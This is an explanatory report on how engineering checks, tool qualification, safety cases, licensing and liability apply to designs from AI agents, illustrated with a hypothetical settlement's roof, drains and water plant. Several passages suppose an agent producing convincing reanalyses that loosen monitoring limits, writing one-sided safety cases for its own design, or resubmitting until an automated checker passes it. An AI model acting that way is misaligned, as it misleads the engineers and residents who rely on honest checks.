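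| Biosphere 2 | Sixteen months of falling oxygen | A large volume of air | Through the door |
| Space station | A gradual loss of function | Stored water and a second source | By spacecraft, within hours |

A flood leaves the least room for mistakes. Most people in New Orleans survived because they left before the storm, acting on a weather forecast that did not depend on the condition of the floodwalls. In the settlement, an alarm that sounds when a basement starts to fill may come too late. A forecast of heavy rain is a better signal to evacuate the basements, even if the designers are confident that the pipes are big enough.

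People have more time to respond to contaminated water, but only if they know about it. Everyone in Nokia could have avoided further exposure immediately by boiling the water or drinking something else, so a faster warning would have done more good than a better treatment plant. Boiling would not help against the salt or other dissolved chemicals that can build up in the settlement's water loop, because it makes them slightly more concentrated.

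The slower failures could have done much more harm if help had not been close. Soldiers and volunteers distributed clean water in Nokia, Biosphere 2 could buy oxygen, and the space station could wait for a shuttle. A base on Mars would have no such help. Manikkan and colleagues put the communication delay with Earth at up to 44 minutes, and spare parts or a journey home would take months. A design that is acceptable in orbit, where a clogged urine processor is an expensive nuisance, could therefore kill a crew on Mars.

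The settlement is somewhere in between. Its people can go out from under the roof, but it is cold outside and they have no river to drink from. Four thousand people drinking 3 litres each a day need 12 cubic metres daily, or 960 cubic metres for 80 days, which is how long Nokia's restrictions lasted. That would fill a round tank 14 metres across to a depth of a little over 6 metres. The tank would have to be filled with clean water from elsewhere and kept disconnected from the loop, because refilling it from the taps would let the contaminant in.

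## How engineering assures designs in practice

A tank of clean water helps people after a design fails, but someone still has to decide before construction whether the design is good enough. Several industries have rules for making that decision without repeating the designer's calculations.

### Four grades of bridge check

In the early 1970s, bridges in Wales, Australia, Germany and Austria failed during construction. The British government then changed how it approved highway structures. Its engineers would still examine a design's criteria and methods, but not its computations, which an independent checker would have to certify. *CG 300*, from Standards for Highways, follows the same principle. The February 2025 version, since replaced, sorts structures into four categories.

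| Category | Typical structures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m that follow every standard | Another engineer, possibly from the design team |
| 1 | Single spans from 5 m to just under 20 m that follow every standard | Another engineer, possibly from the design team |
| 2 | Anything that fits no other category | A separate team, possibly from the same organisation |
| 3 | Spans over 50 m, unconventional designs, or structures that need sophisticated analysis | A team from another organisation |

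For all but the simplest structures, the designer and checker normally sign an "approval in principle", which records the loads, standards and methods of analysis. The highway authority signs it before detailed design begins, and does not review calculations even if someone submits them. The checkers build their own model and must not exchange calculation sheets with the designers. The two teams may compare results as they go and need not use the same method. The authority resolves any disagreement they cannot settle.

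The settlement's roof is not a highway structure, but its 200-metre span would put it in category 3. The checkers would never see the agent's calculations, so it would not matter that these were too long for a person to repeat. An unfamiliar roof would be a problem, because checkers who don't understand how it might fail can't judge well what to include in their own model.

If a design departs from its approval in principle, the approval is invalid until the authority agrees to a revision. An agent that changed the loads or the method of analysis partway through would therefore send the project back to that stage. This requirement usefully restrains a designer that can produce 200 versions overnight.

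For category 3, however, *CG 300* defines a separate checker as one from a different organisation. Two firms that rely on the same language model could meet that definition and still share the model's errors. An authority might decide that using the same model breaks the rule on independent analytical work, but that rule does not mention shared models.

The categories are also a poor guide to drains. A buried concrete pipe less than 3 metres across, with more than a metre of soil above it, normally belongs in category 0. The settlement's 1.2-metre main drain would therefore get the lightest check. That check may be enough to ensure the pipe won't collapse, but homes can still flood if it is too narrow.

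Another rule protects people even when every check has missed a fault. The public may not use a structure, or enter any area where their safety depends on it, until the authority has accepted a certificate confirming that the contractor built it as agreed. Taken literally, this rule would have kept traffic off the road under the Florida footbridge.

### Germany's checking engineers

In Germany, a licensed *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer, runs a private practice but checks structures on behalf of the building authority. Candidates need at least ten years' experience, including responsibility for demanding structures and for supervising construction, and must prove their theoretical knowledge to a state commission (Hennecke, 2021, *Vier-Augen-Prinzip erhöht die Sicherheit am Bau*). Once licensed, they continue to design structures of their own, which keeps them in touch with practice.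 They attest that the structural calculations are correct and complete and that the contractor followed them, and the authority relies on this when it lets people use the building.

A Bavarian ordinance, published by Gesetze Bayern, excludes checkers who have worked on the project as designer, author of the calculations, site manager or contractor, or who have any other reason to be biased. The authority commissions the checking engineer, whereas in Britain the designer proposes the checker and the authority agrees. The Bavarian arrangement seems better, because the designers of the Florida bridge bargained their reviewer's fee down by almost half, which they could not have done if the state had hired the reviewer. In a related German scheme, though, the building's owner hires the checker.

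Hennecke is vice-president of the checking engineers' federation, so he is hardly neutral. He does not report how many errors the federation's members find, and *CG 300* gives no such figures for Britain. Britain could collect them with little extra work, because checkers must already report to the authority whenever they think part of a design needs to change. Until somebody publishes the totals, the evidence for these schemes comes from experiments with planted errors and investigations of failures.

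### When nobody would notice a tool's mistake

*CG 300* makes designers and checkers responsible for ensuring that each program they use is accurate and suits the job. IStructE's 2026 guide, *Calculation models*, offers a quality assurance and control framework for developing, using and verifying calculation models that run in software. Aviation has stricter rules, which base the evidence required for a tool on what would happen if an error in it went unnoticed.

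The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tools. If a tool replaces or shortens a required step and nobody verifies its output, it needs qualification, which is formal evidence that it can be trusted for a particular job. For the most critical software, a tool that writes part of the program needs the highest of five qualification levels, because it can put a mistake into the aircraft. A tool that only looks for mistakes normally needs the lowest, because the worst it can do is miss one. It moves up a level if engineers use its results to justify skipping other checks.

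Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control systems people depend on, has similar rules. Under ISO 26262, the standard for cars, engineers first ask whether a fault in a software tool could introduce a dangerous error or let one through. They then ask how likely someone is to prevent or catch that error. If they are confident that someone would, the tool needs no qualification.

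Suppose the settlement's agent writes the input file for a solver. If a separate team builds its own model and compares the results, the team should catch most mistakes in the file, so the agent needs little or no qualification. If the engineers only read the agent's summary, the agent needs the strictest level of qualification.

A language model would be hard to qualify to that level. Engineers qualify a tool by writing down what it should do, testing a fixed version against that description, and repeating the work when the tool changes. Nobody can write a complete description for an agent that is supposed to use judgement. The version may not stay fixed either, since Yang and Wang saw Opus 5's results drop sharply within about a day under the same model name.

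It would be much easier to qualify small programs that check the agent's work, such as one that confirms the forces balance at every node. These programs would need more evidence than an ordinary checking tool, because the settlement would use them in place of human checks.

### Marks for a model

A new airliner can fly many test hours before it carries passengers. NASA, by contrast, often builds only one copy of a system and has few chances to test it where it will operate, so it depends more on models. The settlement has much the same problem with its roof.

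NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) gives engineers a common way to judge a model's results, and a NASA handbook (2026) explains how to use the standard. The assessment covers eleven factors. Five concern the model itself, including its data, verification and validation. The other six concern a particular use of the model, including input quality, uncertainty, and how much the results change when the inputs do.

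The scale runs from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a 4 for validation means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system in full operation. A model of an unbuilt roof cannot earn a 4 because there is no real roof to measure. The software company ESRD describes the marks as ordinal assessments of how mature a process is, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good. For that reason, nobody should average the eleven marks into one score, which would also let excellent paperwork hide weak validation.

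Complying with the standard does not make a model good. According to NASA's software handbook, engineers following the original edition had to document whatever they had done or state clearly that they had done nothing. This is still valuable because decision-makers can see what is missing. Engineers must also report when a result breaks the model's assumptions or goes outside its limits.

Requiring a warning whenever a model goes beyond its tested range could save lives in the settlement. If engineers had tested the treatment plant only at 10 milligrams of a contaminant per litre, a predicted level of 20 would have to carry that warning.

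The 2026 handbook extends the approach to AI models that predict how a real system will behave. Engineers should examine where the training data came from and test the model on separate data. They should make sure the training data include abnormal conditions and are not "too clean" to prepare the model for noisy measurements. Developers often publish a model but keep its training data private, which NASA warns may make evaluation difficult or impossible.

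An agent might also train a fast substitute for the hydraulic model to compare thousands of drain layouts. The substitute has all the limitations of the original model and some of its own, so the engineers should run the chosen layout through the original. The standard is less useful for language models that only help with writing or notes. But if an agent prepares a model's inputs, the assessors have to consider how that affects the credibility of the results.

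### Adding up barriers

Water engineers measure the removal of germs in logs. Removing 90% of a virus is a 1-log reduction, 99% is 2 logs, and 99.9999% is 6 logs. When water passes through several treatment processes in turn, the surviving fractions multiply, so the log reductions add.

California has detailed rules for direct potable reuse, in which treated sewage enters the drinking-water supply without a long stay underground or in a reservoir. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains that the state started from the highest density of germs it expected in raw sewage and calculated the reduction needed to make the water safe. For viruses, it assumed up to a billion per litre of sewage and tolerated about one in 3 million litres of drinking water. The ratio is

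10⁹ / (3.3 × 10⁻⁷) = 3 × 10¹⁵,

or about 15.5 logs, which the state rounded to 16. The figures for the parasites *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium* are 10 and 11.

Designers have to provide more than this. *Pathogen Control*, in the California Code of Regulations, sets design totals of 20, 14 and 15 logs. At least four processes must each contribute at least 1 log against each kind of germ, and no process can count for more than 6 logs, however well it performs in tests. The processes must normally include a membrane that holds germs back, a chemical that inactivates them and ultraviolet (UV) light.

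The table shows a possible plant for the settlement, with credits for viruses only.

| Process | Everything working | UV lamps off | Membrane torn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reverse-osmosis membrane | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| UV light | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Chlorine | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 18 |

If the lamps are off, the total is below 16 logs, so the control system must stop the supply automatically. If a membrane is torn, the supply can continue, but the operators must act immediately to restore the membrane and must tell the state within 24 hours that fewer than four processes are working. The plant must also reach the full 20 logs at least 90% of the time.

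Short failures matter because they can account for most of the germs that get through in a year. If a plant achieves 20 logs for 99% of the year and 14 logs for the other 1%, its average over the year is only 16 logs. Nobody could detect this by testing the drinking water, since a laboratory would have to search millions of litres to find a single virus. Operators instead rely on continuous measurements, such as the UV dose.

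Engineers first run a challenge test to establish what those measurements mean. They add a large, known quantity of a germ, or a harmless substitute, and measure how much gets through under different conditions. The process is credited with no more removal than it achieved in 95% of the tests.

This method doesn't depend on who designed the plant, but it would exclude a dosing schedule that no chemist can explain, because engineers have to identify how each process removes germs, what could weaken it, and which measurement would reveal a problem. A licensed engineer has to write the test plan and report. The trade association WateReuse (2024) adds that one agency must be ultimately responsible for compliance, and that the chief operator must hold the state's highest certificate.

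The sum is valid only if all the water goes through every process. If one part in a million leaks past the whole plant, the total reduction cannot exceed 6 logs. For a settlement that treats 400 cubic metres a day, that leak would be less than half a litre a day. The open valve in Nokia was a much larger bypass, and no improvement to the treatment plant would have compensated for it. The credits also apply only to germs. Ultraviolet light does not remove salt, so the recycling loop still needs a mass balance for each dissolved contaminant.

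### Trying out the real thing

A physical test can reveal errors that the designer, the checker and the building code all share, but a full-size test may be impractical. To load the settlement's whole roof with an assumed 2 kilonewtons of snow per square metre, engineers would need about 6,400 cubic metres of water, nearly seven times the 80-day drinking reserve. They would probably have to load one section at a time, which would not test how the whole roof shares the load.

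Load tests work best on ductile structures. As these approach their limit, the sag grows faster than the load, and some of it remains when the load is removed. A brittle part may give no such warning. If its deflection stays proportional to the load until it breaks at 100 kilonewtons, the readings at 95 still look normal. The test may even start an unseen crack that weakens the structure. A test in summer is also weak evidence about welds that become brittle in winter.

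Commissioning, the trial running of a finished system before handover, has similar limits for drains. Filling the main drain to its design flow of 1.9 cubic metres a second for ten minutes would take 1,140 cubic metres of water. A camera survey and a smaller flow can show that the pipes connect, slope the right way and have no blockages, but the drain's capacity in a severe storm will still be known only from calculation.

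A contaminant can take most of a year to build up naturally in the recycling loop, but engineers can test the loop sooner by adding the contaminant at the start. Suppose the design assumes that treatment removes half the contaminant, so that the level settles at 19.6 milligrams per litre. The engineers fill the loop with water at that level and run it without letting anyone drink from it. If the assumption is right, the level stays at 19.6. If treatment can remove only 8 milligrams per litre per pass, the level rises to about 21.4 after the first pass. Engineers can find the fault this way in three days, but only for contaminants that someone thought to add.

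Staged occupation means letting people in gradually and checking the systems at each stage. It is a good way to test the recycling loop, since a few dozen volunteers could produce realistic waste while drinking water from a separate supply. It barely tests the roof, because the snow load doesn't depend on how many people live underneath.

Gradual loading can also mislead when a system has a threshold, because a test that stops just below it may show little sign of the problem. London's Millennium Bridge swayed sideways when crowds crossed it on its opening day in 2000. The engineers later sent walkers across one span in growing numbers. With 156 people the deck hardly moved, but with 166 it began to sway strongly.

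### Deciding in advance when to act

The observational method lets engineers start building before they know exactly how the ground will behave. Ralph Peck set it out in 1969, and Eurocode 7, the European standard for foundations and earthworks, contains a version of it. Before construction starts, engineers set limits on movement, estimate the range of movement they expect, and show that the actual movement will probably stay within the limits. They also plan how they will measure the movement and what they will do if it exceeds a limit. The instruments and the response must be fast enough to prevent harm.

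Suppose a column supporting the settlement's roof can sink 50 millimetres before it damages the structure, and the engineers have installed jacks that can lift it. They measure the column every four weeks, and need a week to decide and two weeks to use the jacks, so it could sink for seven more weeks before they finish. If it sinks 1 millimetre a week, they must act at 43 millimetres or earlier. If it sinks 5 millimetres a week, they must act by 15. But if they expect 20 millimetres of harmless movement, that would trigger the 15-millimetre limit, so they need more frequent readings, a faster response or a different foundation. No movement limit can protect a brittle joint that fails without warning.

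People can also raise the limits that measurements are checked against. In 2004 a deep excavation beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway collapsed and killed four workers. Instruments had shown the retaining walls moving more than predicted, but the contractor revised the analysis to fit the measurements and raised the limits. The connections that held the steel props against the walls were too weak and lost strength suddenly once overloaded.

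An AI agent could produce such a revised analysis in minutes, and it might look convincing. The settlement should therefore require the planned response before anyone reinterprets the readings. The method also requires a design that people can still change. For example, they can add props to an excavation but can't easily widen a drain under finished houses.

### Putting the evidence into one argument

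A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The argument has a main claim supported by smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A simplified case for the settlement might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
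|---|---|---|
| The list of loads is complete | A second list by people who had not seen the agent's | A load missing from both lists |
| The roof can carry those loads | A certificate of balanced forces, buckling checks and a separate model | Wrong supports in both models |
| The joints are ductile | Full-size tests in the cold | Different steel or welding on site |
| The drains can carry the worst storm considered | A hydraulic model and a survey of the finished pipes | High water at the outlet |
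| The water stays safe to drink | Challenge tests, mass balances and continuous monitoring | A contaminant that nobody listed |

The table makes it easier to see that strong evidence for one claim does not support another, and that doubts add up. If engineers are 95% sure of each of the five claims, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. If the doubts are independent, it is about 77%.

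Critics of safety cases worry that the people who write them will look only for evidence that a system is safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe, which a careful safety case should have revealed.

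Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 programs, has argued that anyone who tries to show that a system is safe will tend to overlook evidence against it. She would rather engineers try to show how it could be unsafe. Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives reviewers something to attack. Both are right, but reviewers need enough time and some reason to look for faults.

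Language models make this problem worse because they can write a fluent argument for almost any design. The settlement should not let the agent write the safety case for the roof it designed. Someone else should fill in the last column of the table before the results arrive, and the safety case should list every remaining doubt.

### Software that checks permit applications

Building authorities have begun to automate some of their checks. Singapore's CORENET X system accepts digital building models and checks parts of them against the regulations. After the fires of January 2025, Los Angeles officials turned to AI software from the company Archistar to check plans for rebuilt homes faster. Programs like these are best at checking rules about things they can read or measure in the plans, such as a building's height or a corridor's width.

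Zhang and El-Gohary (2017) published one of the few measurements of the accuracy of automated building-code checking. Their system translated the text of a code into logical rules and checked a digital model of a building against them. In a test on one building, covering only the numerical requirements in the code's chapter on concrete, it found 98.7% of the violations, and 87.6% of the violations it reported were real.

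Even a perfect program of this kind would confirm only that the submitted information meets the written rules. If an agent labels a wall as fire-resistant for an hour, the program compares that label with the required time but does not check what the wall is made of. Authorities should also limit how often an agent can resubmit a design, because each extra attempt makes a false pass more likely.

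## Who answers for the design, and what engineers report

However much software helps to check a design, a licensed or chartered person, called the responsible engineer, must still accept professional responsibility for it. If the settlement's roof falls, a court can order that engineer to pay damages and a licensing board can take away their licence, but neither can punish a language model. In its policy statement on AI, ASCE (2024) argues that civil engineers should remain responsible because nobody can hold AI accountable and it cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement.

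### What the professional bodies expect

Once a designer issues work for review, IStructE expects a competent human engineer, chartered or licensed, to check it and accept responsibility for its correctness. It strongly discourages firms from letting a language model decide whether a design is correct without human review, because these models lack the experience and judgement to recognise "subtle but serious errors". Designers may still use a language model to look for omissions in their own reasoning before they issue the work.

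IStructE adds a rule for category 2 and 3 bridge checks, which need a separate team. The designer must record which language model they used, and the checker should not use that model or any tool built on it. Many in-house tools are renamed commercial models, so two firms can share a model without knowing it. The rule fills a gap in *CG 300*, but IStructE's guidance does not bind highway authorities. The rule also protects only partially, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

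Parts of the guidance rest on how models behaved in 2025. IStructE advises against letting a language model perform calculations, and supports this advice with a list of weaknesses that GPT-4 wrote in June 2025. The advice matters less for an agent that uses a solver. IStructE also says that engineers cannot "currently" rely on language models as independent checkers. Newer evidence supports this, because most of the designs that Jiang and colleagues' language-model judges accepted in 2026 broke a limit. But those judges didn't have the solver's results. Since IStructE limits its position to the present, it may change it if experiments with better-equipped checkers go well.

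*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), considers a case close to the settlement's water system. A licensed environmental engineer used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and plans for changing groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who normally reviewed the engineer's reports had retired. The engineer checked the report carefully against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

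NSPE's ethics board decided that drafting the plans with AI was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer was at fault for not staying in "responsible charge", the American term for real control over engineering work. NSPE defines this as taking part from conception to completion, and reviewing finished drawings is not enough. An engineer who received the settlement's roof as a complete design would therefore fail NSPE's test, even if a flawless certificate came with it.

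The board reached similar conclusions about earlier technology. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal documents produced with computer-aided design if they had directed the work. In a later case, it ruled that an engineer acted unethically by buying a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by clicking on "Highways", then offering design services without any experience in the field. ASCE (2025) warns that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers beyond their competence in the same way. In the settlement, a structural engineer should not take on the recycling loop just because an agent seems competent in the chemistry.

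Many countries allow only "competent persons" to carry out design. IStructE asks whether a firm that gives design work to AI meets this requirement, but leaves the question open. It also worries that AI may take over the tasks from which graduates learn, and suggests keeping AI tools from the most junior engineers until they can show that they understand the process. Wala (2025), in *An ethical framework for AI in structural engineering*, calls professional judgement the primary safeguard and lists its erosion among the risks. Firms that depend on their engineers' judgement therefore have to give them enough work without AI to develop it.

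These duties fall on the engineers who use AI. NSPE also wants people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet professional licensing standards. That would extend the standards to staff at AI companies, but NSPE's position statement is not law.

### Must an engineer be able to reproduce the design?

The strictest rule comes from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, which licenses engineers. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to be able to understand the results fully and to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

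If this meant reproducing the output by hand, it would forbid most large modern buildings. But the board doesn't seem to count a conventional solver as an AI program, so an engineer can comply by building a separate model and running it in one. Being too large for hand calculation therefore doesn't rule out a design. An agent's speed isn't a legal obstacle either, because the engineer seals only one of the 200 versions. They do need enough time to check that one properly.

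Whether an engineer could reproduce the agent's output for an unfamiliar design depends on what "output" means. If it means the drawings, the engineer would have to independently produce the same arrangement of thousands of irregular members, which nobody could do. Even the agent might not produce that arrangement twice. If it means the conclusion that this particular roof can carry its load, an engineer could reproduce it by checking a certificate of balanced forces. The second reading is more sensible because the people under the roof need it to stand, whether or not somebody else could have designed it.

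Other sources support the looser reading. The research institute of the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), which represents engineering firms, interviewed 21 people, including licensing officials, lawyers and insurers. Its report, *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), says engineers need to know enough to evaluate an AI-assisted analysis independently, which is a weaker requirement than being able to reproduce it. Naser, an engineering academic whose work on liability is discussed below, accepts conservative upper and lower bounds where exact formulas are impractical. The lower-bound theorem for ductile structures provides one such bound.

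The requirement to understand the results is harder to satisfy with a certificate. An engineer who cannot explain how the roof might fail also cannot tell which certificates are missing, and might accept a proof of strength without noticing that nobody had checked for buckling. Verified tools can therefore replace an engineer's calculations, but the engineer still has to know what needs calculating.

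A licensing board could reasonably be more flexible about small parts that people can test repeatedly than about a single structure over four thousand people. People often rely safely on things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, but they had seen it work in a huge number of patients. Engineers can get similar evidence about a filter cartridge that a factory makes by the thousand, because they can test hundreds of cartridges until they fail. They can't do this with the roof, because the settlement will build only one.

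None of these documents deals directly with a design that no engineer understands. But the North Carolina board expects engineers to be able to answer questions about the decisions in a design, and that offers a workable test. Before the responsible engineer seals the design for the settlement's roof, a reviewer could pick ten structural members and ask what would happen if each one failed. The engineer would write down the answers before anyone ran the cases in a solver. An engineer who got most of them wrong should not seal the design.

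Having to sign for a design gives an engineer a strong reason to check it, but not the time or ability to do so. Louis Berger certified the plans for the Florida footbridge without analysing the joint that failed. If the settlement makes someone sign for a roof they cannot assess, residents will have someone to sue, but the signature won't make the roof safer.

### Identical designs, different liability

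In many legal systems, a person harmed by an engineer's mistake must show negligence, meaning that the engineer took less care than a competent colleague would have. Under strict product liability, the injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Naser (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, argues that an engineer's records can affect which of these standards applies.

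He imagines two mid-rise buildings with identical steel connections, which an engineer designed with the help of machine learning. For the first building, the engineer checks the program's results by hand where formulas exist and uses conservative bounds elsewhere. The records explain every change to the program's recommendations and state which steels and connection types the program can handle. Another engineer could use these records to reproduce the design without the program. For the second building, the engineer copies the connections from a software company's website, checks a handful and files the company's claim of 95% reliability.

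Naser expects a court to judge the first engineer by the ordinary standard of professional care. For the second building, he thinks claimants could argue that the design was a defective product. They could also accuse the engineer of "plan stamping", which means sealing somebody else's work without exercising any judgement.

Naser cites no court decisions, so this is an engineer's forecast, not settled law. He attributes the difference mainly to documentation, although the two engineers did different amounts of checking. If 95% reliability means that 5% of the connections are wrong, five random checks would find no errors 77% of the time. The second engineer therefore has little reason to believe the building is safe, even though it is safe in Naser's example.

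Strict liability threatens engineers, but it might help the settlement's residents, who could struggle to prove that anyone had been careless with a design nobody understood. Even if they won, they might not be paid, because the software company's contract may limit its liability and the engineer's insurance may not cover defective products.

Naser uses his second pair of buildings to examine disclosure. Eighteen months after people move in, the owner turns part of the building into dense storage, and a moderate wind cracks some partitions. The structure is safe, but the owner complains that nobody mentioned machine learning or its limits. Naser argues that engineers should disclose information if a reasonable owner might have decided differently because of it. NSPE's ethics board found no duty to disclose the use of AI unless the contract requires it, though the board favours openness when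 AI plays a substantial role. IStructE advises engineers always to tell clients what they use AI for. IStructE's advice is the safest for the settlement, because engineers who alter the roof in twenty years will need to know which conditions the agent's model did not cover.

The third pair concerns sensors that detect damage around a building's columns. Staff must call the engineer when a risk index passes 0.65, but moving furniture keeps setting off the alarm, so the engineer raises the limit to 0.70. In one building, a formal document restricts the new limit to brief peaks and keeps the 0.65 limit for special conditions, such as large events or heavy equipment. In the other, the engineer emails only the new number. When heavy exhibition equipment pushes the index to 0.68, only the first building's staff call the engineer. Both limits were technically reasonable, but the email left out the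 conditions that made the higher one safe.

The lawyers and insurers whom the ACEC Research Institute interviewed generally agree that liability comes from careless practice, not from AI itself. Participants advise firms to record the reason for each engineering decision rather than every exchange with an AI system. They also think courts may one day ask why a firm did not use AI to help review a design. If AI reviewers become good at finding errors, a firm that refuses to use them could seem careless.

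### What insurance can cover

Engineers usually carry professional liability insurance, which pays when their negligence causes a loss. Naser expects it to cover claims about his first building, but notes that product liability insurance has different terms and exclusions. The ACEC Research Institute advises firms to reassess their insurance as they use more AI. Many may not have done so. Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin (2026) write in the legal publication Law360 that AI already does substantive work on construction projects, often without anyone asking how that affects liability.

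Timing makes this harder for drains than for many other products. A professional liability policy usually covers claims made while it is in force, whenever the mistake happened. If the settlement's main drain is too narrow, homes there might not flood for 20 years. By then the design firm may have closed, or its insurer may have stopped covering AI-assisted work.

Errors are also harder to insure against when many designs come from the same agent. Insurers can pay claims because most customers don't have a disaster in the same year. If one agent underestimates the load from drifting snow on a thousand roofs, a single winter could bring a thousand claims. An insurer might respond by capping its total payout for claims involving the same model, or by requiring a separate check that doesn't use that model. The check would do more for the people under the roofs, because it could catch the error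 before a roof collapses.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers design tools

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight. One high-risk category, critical infrastructure, covers AI systems that serve as safety components in the "management and operation" of road traffic, digital infrastructure, and electricity, heating, gas and water supplies.

This category almost certainly leaves out tools that only design infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Systems that only support or optimise other work do not count. The operator's national government must also have designated it as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure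 Spotlight* (2026).

The water category includes waste water. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems are an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. For roads, one example is a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges. These systems all monitor infrastructure that already exists. An agent that chooses the width of a drain before anyone lays it does not manage or operate the drain. The Commission includes some road network planning among the services covered, but a planning tool would still have to perform a safety function to qualify. The settlement's roof isn't in any of the listed sectors.

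An AI system can also be high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs outside safety approval. The product must fall under one of a list of laws, which the European Commission describes as exhaustive. The list includes laws on machinery, lifts and pressure equipment, but none on the design of buildings or drains. These laws could cover a pressure vessel in the settlement's treatment plant, along with AI software that controls it. An agent that designed the vessel and then played no further role would not be part of the product.

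An agent that sizes a drain therefore falls outside the high-risk rules, while one that later runs the pumps might fall inside them. The pump agent's status is uncertain because assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and Tian and colleagues' pumping agents could fall back on the ordinary controls. Regulating operation more strictly than design seems the wrong way round, since design mistakes are much harder to correct than operating mistakes. One defence is that building codes and licensing already cover design, whereas no engineer signs for each decision of an automatic pump. That defence works only if the engineer who signs the design can check it.

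The duties are also not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed those for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although McCann FitzGerald notes that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) points out that the guidelines are not law but that regulators will start from them.

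Companies that supply general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but none of this shows whether a model can design a roof.

### What engineers report

Survey estimates of how many people in construction use AI vary widely. Bluebeam, which sells software to the industry, surveyed 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals around the world, and 27% said they used AI in their operations, according to ASCE. In an early 2026 survey of construction professionals by RICS, a professional body for surveyors, about two-thirds of respondents reported some use (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026).

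Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as use.

| Survey | Sample | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebeam | 1,000 | Use in operations | 27% |
| RICS | 1,883 | Any use, including early trials | About two-thirds |
| RICS | 1,883 | Regular use in specific processes, or wider use | About 23% |

RICS asked how far organisations had adopted AI in their construction projects, and 39% of respondents chose early trials. Another 19% reported regular use in specific processes, and about 4% widespread or full use. Someone whose firm had tried a chatbot on one project might report some AI use to RICS but answer no to Bluebeam. Bluebeam's survey is also older, and use is growing quickly. In RICS's 2025 survey, just over half of construction respondents reported some use, and only 12% reported regular use in specific processes.

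The samples differ too. Bluebeam concentrated on people who lead decisions about digital technology, which probably raised its figure. RICS surveyed chartered surveyors and other professionals, and adjusted its global results so that British respondents did not dominate them. Neither survey gives a separate figure for structural engineers or for people who design drains and treatment plants. An organisation can count as a user even if it only uses AI to write reports, so none of these percentages measures how many designs AI has helped to produce.

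There is less evidence about trust. RICS's respondents expected AI to have the most effect on comparing design options over the next five years, and ranked safety near the bottom. One worried that newly qualified colleagues were already using AI and "blindly trusting it". RICS also asked whether organisations followed its standard on responsible AI use, which took effect in March 2026. Among construction respondents, 43% either said theirs did not or were unaware of the standard, and being unaware was the more common answer.

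The US National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) studied structural engineers more directly. It found that engineers commonly used the AI built into familiar software, and that senior engineers wanted younger colleagues to master the fundamentals before relying on AI. Built-in AI may be easier to overlook. For example, an engineer may not realise that a suggested beam size comes from a language model when it appears in the same window as the solver's results.

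Nearly all 21 of the ACEC Research Institute's participants mentioned invented or inaccurate results, but few considered them the profession's greatest concern. They were more concerned about how firms review the work. An owner of public infrastructure said, "I care whether the answer is right." The institute selected the participants for their experience with AI, so their agreement does not show what most engineers think.

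People also tend to overstate how thoroughly they check. A more useful survey would ask engineers about the last design they signed: which parts AI drafted, which of those they checked with a separate model, and how many hours the check took. An auditor could then compare a sample of the answers with the project files.
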